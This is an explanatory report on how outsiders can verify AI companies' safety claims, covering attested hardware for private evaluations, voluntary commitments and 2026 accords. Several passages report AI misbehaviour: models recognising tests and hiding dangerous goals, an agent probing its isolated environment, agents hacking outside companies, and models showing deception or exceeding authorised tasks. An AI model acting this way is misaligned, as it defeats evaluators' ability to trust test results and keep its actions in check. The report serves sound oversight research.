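All of this originally depended on Apple's own chips, so users had to trust the company making the promise. That changed somewhat in 2026, when the service expanded to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, hardware from at least two independent vendors must now attest to the software on any component that could leak user data. Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service, and it can add entries but not remove them. The new servers use NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in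 confidential mode, the same generation that Asad and Grunseid benchmarked. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. A phone checks an attestation before it connects to Google's servers, which run Gemini models on Google's AI chips. Google likewise promises that its staff can't read users' data.

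Anthropic has published a design but has not released a comparable service. It wrote the design with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025, and the two companies called it an early sketch. Servers would have to attest that they were running approved software before they could decrypt customers' prompts or the model's weights. This would help protect customers' privacy and make the weights harder to steal.

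None of the three companies uses these systems to prove that a model is safe, or that anyone has tested it. Apple could probably add a proof of testing without much new technology. Its servers already protect the model's files against tampering the same way they protect the code, so a log entry could link a model's fingerprint to a test score, as Schnabl and colleagues propose.

### A first pilot with a stand-in model

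In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute tried out a joint test in which neither side would see the other's secrets. They used an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode on Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that they used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions.

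Each side first published a fake version of its asset, which let a researcher write the test code without seeing the real assets. Both sides then read and approved the code, and the hardware ran it. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. A 5% slowdown from confidential mode would have added less than four seconds.

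The pilot was a trial run of the procedure, and five rows were too few to show much about safety. The pilot also let the researcher see the model's architecture, which a company with a closed model would not want.

### What the Attestable Audits prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's cloud. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversation. The model ran on an ordinary processor because the protected areas they used had no access to a GPU.

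| Set-up | Tokens a second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected area, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No protection, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No protection, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No protection, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Running the protected prototype on a CPU cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but by its own figures that is the ratio for an unprotected CPU. Protection slowed the model by only 10% on the same number of cores, but it doubled the cost because it required renting a larger machine. Nearly all of the rest of the gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU.

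Even so, the cost is small for a test that a company runs once per model. A test of a million tokens would cost $58 instead of $1.20, though it would take about six days instead of 83 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. The later GPU benchmarks showed losses of a few per cent, which suggests that this estimate was too pessimistic.

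Memory limits forced the team to test a compressed copy with 4-bit weights. They propose that a company could prove that the copy came from the original, test the copy, and serve the original. That would be weaker evidence for a safety commitment than testing the version customers get. The original scored 7.5 percentage points higher on general knowledge, partly because of its higher precision. The rates of toxic output were much closer, at 2.4% for the compressed copy and 2.6% for the original.

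### The first test of a closed model

In August 2026 Google let two outside groups test one of its models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with questions that Google was not supposed to see. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up, in which the model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that studies how to audit AI companies, used questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had processed before. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

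Google said its motive was the reliability of scores. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has seen the questions to a student who has peeked at the exam. An evaluator who sends questions through an ordinary API has to trust the company not to keep them, and the questions can end up in later training data by accident.

The harder problem was secret code. If only the data is secret, two parties can agree on a public program, check the attestation to confirm that the hardware is running it, and then send in their data. But Google's program for running the model contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's grading program may too. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code. Each side can approve the other's code without reading the hidden parts, because a software tool checks that those parts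 use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of those operations can send data out.

The pilot fell short of this design. Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect or restrict all of the code. AVERI was told this and went ahead. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the evaluators had to trust Google for part of that guarantee. The procedure also ended with the test and had no step to show that the tested weights were the ones Google serves to customers.

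Outsiders learned nothing about how safe the model is. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. The pilot also didn't produce a new measurement of overhead, since its figure of under 5% comes from NVIDIA. Trask and colleagues, half of whom list Google as an affiliation, found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

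### What practitioners think is ready

Over 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods at a workshop in May 2026, hosted by the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), reports that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods and is commercially useful. Such proof would benefit the company running the model as well as its customers, because it would reveal whether an employee or an intruder had tampered with the model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties each output to a specific set of weights.

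According to the summary, however, confidential computing is typically not practical for large-scale training or for models whose weights take up several terabytes. Such models have to be spread over many machines, and confidential mode is slowest when data moves between machines. Zero-knowledge proofs fast enough to keep up with a frontier model seemed plausible "in coming years". The summary lists evidence about training, such as how much computing a run used, as a direction for future research.

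This partly conflicts with Harack's view that the industry could apply the 2024 pilot's approach at scale today. Harack may be right about models that fit on one server, but the published pilots offer little evidence that the approach would work today for a company's largest models, since even the pilot with a closed model used a single GPU.

### Does proof follow paying customers?

The order of events suggests that companies prove the claims that customers will pay for. Apple sells devices partly on privacy, and it built a new operating system and a guarded supply chain for its servers to extend that selling point to AI. No customer was paying for the safety pilots. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records that the foundation Open Philanthropy granted OpenMined $10.9 million over two years to work on such tests. MINT Research reports that AVERI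 took no payment for its test of Gemini.

So few systems can't establish what caused this order. Another possible explanation is that privacy is technically easier to prove. It is easier to prove than the results of joint tests, which have to protect two sets of secrets instead of one. But the explanation is much less convincing for the simpler promise to serve the tested model. Four researchers at one university built a prototype for that on rented machines, while Apple had to design its own servers. If ease mattered most, large vendors should already offer attested model identity, but Ansari found none that did.

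Regulation may matter more. European privacy law has allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover since 2018, whereas laws that require safety audits are only now arriving. Illinois passed one in July 2026, which from January 2028 will require AI developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on confidential testing, to inform voluntary standards. If companies start to offer attested test results around 2028 without much demand from customers, that would be good evidence that regulation matters more.

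Secrecy clearly slowed the Google pilot, where the proprietary code was the part AVERI could not check. Apple had less to lose by publishing its server software, because it earns its money from devices. But secrecy also creates demand for attested hardware. A company that wants outside testing without handing over its weights has few other options, and an evaluator whose test questions are classified has even fewer.

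Companies may also prefer proofs that can't reveal anything embarrassing. Apple decides what its servers do and then proves that they do it, whereas a company that lets outsiders publish a proved test score doesn't know in advance what the score will be. In the disclosure model described earlier, companies that expect a poor score stay silent as long as silence is common. The confidential report on Gemini is at least consistent with that.

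Customer demand explains the choice of privacy better than technical ease does, but regulation and fear of bad results fit the evidence about as well. Under any of these explanations, the safety-related fact companies are most likely to prove next is which model they are serving. Customers have a reason to want this proof, the company can use it to detect tampering, and an honest company knows beforehand that it will pass.

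### What a proved test result leaves open

A proof of a test result shows that a specific test ran on a specific model and produced a specific score, but not that the test measures safety. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that for some claims no behavioural test is enough. A model that hides a dangerous goal during testing gives the same answers as a model that never had one, so proving that the answers are genuine doesn't distinguish them.

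Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge limits to their argument. Behavioural tests are good evidence that a model has a capability, and often good enough for narrower properties such as demographic bias. It is harder to use them to show that something is absent, such as deception or a hidden goal, and Seth and Sankarapu find that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence of such absence.

A model can hide a goal selectively only if it has some ability to recognize when it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu list this ability as one reason why behavioural tests are not enough for AI agents, and cite experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use. A model with this ability may still behave the same way in tests as elsewhere, but its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

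Attested hardware can't prevent a model from recognizing a test by its questions, because the model has to read the questions that the hardware hides from the company. A model can also recognize a test from its environment. In an experiment that UK AISI published in April 2026, an AI agent in an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite measures to prevent this.

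Even a weak test is more useful when nobody can misreport the result, but how much more depends on the test. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous hidden goal, that safe models always pass, and that, without proof, companies report half of all failures as passes. A good test exposes 90% of the dangerous models. If dangerous models recognise the test 95% of the time and then behave perfectly, the same test exposes only 4.5% of them (0.05 × 90%).

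| Share of dangerous models the test exposes | Chance that a model reported as passing is dangerous, without proof | The same chance, with proof |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| 4.5% | 9.8% | 9.6% |

Proof cuts the remaining risk by about four fifths with the good test, but makes almost no difference with the one that models recognize as a test, because there are hardly any failures to misreport. With that test, the risk also stays close to the 10% that people would have assumed without a test. Proof is therefore most useful for the tests that Seth and Sankarapu consider sound, such as those for bias or for the presence of a capability.

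A proof prevents misreporting only if it covers the right thing. Trask and colleagues mention a company that privately tested 27 variants of a model on a public leaderboard, then published the best one's score. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score will typically be about two standard errors too high through luck alone. A proof that the score is genuine won't reveal this, but a public log of every attempt would. Schnabl and colleagues' design records the results in such a log, but outsiders would also need to know that the company ran no trials elsewhere.

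A proved result also applies only to the version with that fingerprint. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to also examine earlier versions from the training run, because warning signs may appear during training and disappear before release. MINT Research describes an experiment that put a version of OpenAI's o3 model in a scenario about breaking a promise. A late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one.

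Proof is useful even when the test is poor. With the signed statements in the Attestable Audits design, a customer who received a dangerous answer could show it to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something, and the company couldn't claim that the answer came from a different model.

Attested hardware might also allow better tests. Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine a model's internal numerical values, where a hidden goal may leave traces that don't appear in its answers. They cite experiments in which simple statistical tools applied to those values caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. They don't consider such methods mature enough to rely on alone, and independent evaluators rarely get the access the methods require. Harack argues that confidential computing could let developers grant deeper access safely. An evaluator could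 run these tools on a closed model inside protected hardware and take away only the results.

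## What happened to commitments made without proof

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024 (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). The government set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for evidence that the companies had kept them, and found it for only 53% of what the average company had promised.

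### Which promises left evidence

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from the commitments' own wording. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

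OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The differences between promises were even larger than those between companies.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence | How an outsider could check it |
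|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 | Read the report |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | Look at the membership list |
| Report unsuitable uses of the model | 15 of 16 | Read the report |
| Use a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | Ask other members |
| Share information with the government | 2 of 16 | Ask the government |
| Test for every kind of risk listed | 2 of 16 | Examine the full test results |
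| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 | Inspect the company |

The promises with the most evidence of being kept were mostly the easiest to check. They were also easy to keep, and a report on what a model can do helps advertise it.

Bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, don't fit this pattern. A bounty only works if people know about it, so its existence is easy to check, yet companies averaged only 34% on this commitment and eight scored zero. The 92% average for watermarking and similar labels on AI-generated images and sound doesn't fit either, but it is inflated because companies without image or audio models got the points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%.

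Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Eleven companies scored zero and none got all three points, so the average can't be above 20.8%, and 17% is presumably right.

### What the scores cannot show

Promises that are easier to check score higher partly because of the study's method. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish, and that companies can have good reasons to keep security practices secret. The study is therefore better evidence of which promises outsiders can confirm than of which ones companies kept.

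The method can also be too generous. A company could get a point for describing a programme that barely existed, because nobody checked the descriptions. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

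The scores also can't show whether a promise changed what a company did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the early signatories' business better. If so, part of the 69% reflects what those companies would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they did and whether they changed course because of it.

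Sixteen companies made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, and many companies have. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The frameworks commonly failed to state the level of capability at which the company would pause development, so outsiders can't tell when the promise to hold back should take effect. The grades measure the quality of the written plans, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a company followed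 its plan.

### How companies rewrote their own policies

Companies have also changed their promises instead of breaking them. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

Two months later, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, under which it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly, and to make it only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI had announced a change, but they would have to trust its judgement of the risk.

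Anthropic's February 2026 revision, described earlier, dropped its pledge to withhold potentially dangerous models when competitors had nearly caught up. The company argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Gan's game, described by one of the players. The argument may well be correct, but a company that simply wanted to keep selling would make the same one.

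Proof of computation would not have prevented any of these revisions, because the companies made them openly. But it might make some harder to justify. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's exception both depend on what rivals do, which outsiders mostly can't see. If rivals could prove they had comparable safeguards, a company would lose that reason for relaxing its own.

### The promises of 2026

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs in July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A training pause is the kind of commitment rivals would most like to verify, but outsiders had only Altman's word that this one happened.

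On 28 July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the count had passed 1,200 by the next day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

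Outsiders could check little beyond who had signed, because nobody had promised to slow down. The signatories wrote that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that laboratories should start designing these tools voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

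*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the main AI companies in early August and produced a voluntary framework, which it kept private. Because outsiders can't read the framework, they can't check whether the companies keep the promises in it.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September was public, at least. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

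1. The company sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. The controls should also prevent models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks this too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

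The auditor's task is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Because the company decides what the controls are meant to do, an auditor could truthfully approve weak controls that worked as designed. The reports go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them.

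President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The part about hacking is the easiest for outsiders to check, because a company may notice when an AI breaks into its systems. Before the signing, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. But counting disclosures would be a poor way to compare companies, since a company that searches its records carefully will find and report more incidents than one that doesn't look.

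On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company that refuses a test can say that testing wasn't appropriate, so a breach would be hard to prove. The promise to share alerts is slightly firmer, because if an incident became public, the other signatories could say that they had not been alerted.

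The White House accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The companies' promises remain voluntary, and they differ a lot in what outsiders will be able to see.

| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
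| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces one | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether a named auditor confirms the contract | What the auditor may examine |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | The roadmap, and later whether the company met its dates | Whether the controls work |
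| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes them | How strict they are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Whether the company reports a meeting | What the committee decided |

The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* assigns the board committee to review compliance with the accord. But the meeting is only an aim, so a company that never holds it could still claim to have kept its word. The deadline for hiring an auditor is firmer and will be easy to check in January, but a company could meet it by signing a contract on 31 December for a two-year audit, because nobody set a date for finishing.

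### The model OpenAI did not release

None of these promises required OpenAI's most expensive known act of restraint in 2026. On 28 September, the day before the White House signing, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

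Outsiders could see without cryptography that the model wasn't released. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the decision delayed OpenAI by about a month, the length of task that frontier models can complete grew by about 21% in that time, at the rate METR measured. OpenAI can't recover any sales it lost during that month.

The decision suggests that OpenAI's tests can produce a result that stops a release. That matters because a company whose models always pass may be using tests that no model could fail. It also shows that the company has acted on such a result at least once when it had a launch planned.

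But a company that cared only about profit might have done the same. A model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product for customers who want to give it access to their email or code. After the July hacks, another incident could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. If a better model was nearly ready, the loss from skipping one was also fairly small. OpenAI was also considering a stock-market listing, although *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that by mid-September the company had said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

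Invented numbers can illustrate how much these other motives matter. Suppose outsiders think OpenAI is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful company would shelve such a model 90% of the time. If a careless company would shelve it 30% of the time, for commercial reasons, the decision raises the chance that OpenAI is careful from 50% to 75%. If the flaw had been one that customers would never notice, a careless company might have shelved the model only 5% of the time, and the same decision would raise the chance to about 95%. Restraint is therefore better evidence of good intentions when the danger would fall on people other than the company's customers.

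Outsiders can't tell how far below the standard the model fell, whether OpenAI still used it internally, or how much of it went into GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. These scores are consistent with OpenAI having held its standard steady, but they come from OpenAI itself. A proof of the kind Schnabl and colleagues built could confirm the scores, though it wouldn't show why OpenAI made the decision.

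### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to leading AI companies, with offices, access badges and company laptops. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. The evaluators could examine conduct that no proof of a computation covers, such as whether managers ignored a warning from the safety team.

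Huamani and Chan recount that Amodei also ranked possible agreements between governments by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Next would come tests before release, then a "speed limit" on models that develop improved versions of themselves, and finally a slowdown or pause of all AI development. This order roughly follows how much a verifier would have to see. A test before release concerns one finished model, whereas checking a speed limit requires knowing what a company does with its models every day.

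In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require leading laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a laboratory might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A company that waited alone would lose a lot of ground to its competitors. At METR's measured rate, the length of task that frontier models can complete grows by about 46% in 60 days and 76% in 90. This is a strong argument for legally requiring every leading company to wait. Outsiders would find the requirement hard to enforce, because a model that helps researchers inside a company leaves no public trace. Embedded evaluators could examine usage records and interview staff, so this rule depends on them more than the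 other rules do.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that would protect them from competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had objected similarly to the September essay, in which Amodei suggested letting leading laboratories coordinate without breaking antitrust law. Gomez argued that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology.

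The charge has some merit. Audits burden small companies more than large ones, and market leaders that together limit the pace of progress also protect their lead. But the proposed law targets leading laboratories, and a government with the power to block risky training would probably use it on them first. The charge is strongest against standards that the companies write themselves. A legislature could address much of it by having a public agency write the standards and by exempting companies that don't train the most capable models.

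Other critics doubt that evaluators would change much. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that until companies settle and publish what they are committing to, independent audits will be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can find problems, but somebody also has to set measurement standards, make sure that the right people hear about failures, and require the company to fix them.

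Elon Musk suggested that rival companies, including several Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals have a commercial reason to look hard for faults, unlike an auditor who hopes for another contract. They also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, and few companies would want a competitor to examine an unreleased model closely. Double-blind testing of the kind Google piloted could reduce the concern about exposing the model, and a proof that the test produced the reported result would reduce the risk of exaggeration.

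### Can law or reputation do the work of proof?

Law and reputation deter a company from breaking a public promise mostly by raising the penalty, while proof does so by raising the chance of being caught. Suppose a company would gain $50 million by skipping a promised test. If outsiders had a 50% chance of finding out, a penalty of just over $100 million would deter it. If they had a 1% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion. Few courts would impose a penalty that large for one skipped test, so a law needs some way to detect violations.

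Liability works best when harm is visible and easy to trace. The companies that OpenAI's agents hacked could discover the damage, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. A customer who gets answers from a cheaper model than promised may never know, and if a secret training run leads to harm, the victims may not be able to trace it back to the run.

Reputation has a similar weakness. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This general distrust gives a company little reason to behave better than its rivals, because the public can't tell which companies deserve it.

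Law can make promises credible without cryptography, as it does for medical devices. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI and describes voluntary commitments by leading laboratories as the weakest. In its analysis, accountability has three requirements: outsiders can observe a company's conduct, some body can make the company explain it, and the same body can impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meets all three for medical devices that use AI. It reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm and can order a recall. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 such devices.

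Those devices are mostly narrow systems whose performance FDA reviewers can still assess, and none used generative AI. Rost argues that legal powers to demand information become less effective as AI systems grow more capable, because models can recognise when they are being tested, which is also a problem for proofs of test results. These ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost notes that six cases can't separate the effect of capable AI from that of weak institutions.

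In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework built on state laws such as California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require leading laboratories to embed outside evaluators. If Congress passed it, a company could no longer withdraw its evaluators by rewriting a voluntary policy.

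Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers the international cooperation needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" at present. Wachter suggests that governments hold companies responsible for the risks they create, and limit the electricity and water that data centres may use. A government can check a power limit with a meter, without seeing the company's secrets. But a meter reading doesn't show whether the power was used for training or for serving customers, so the limit would restrict both, and it would weaken as chips and software became more efficient.
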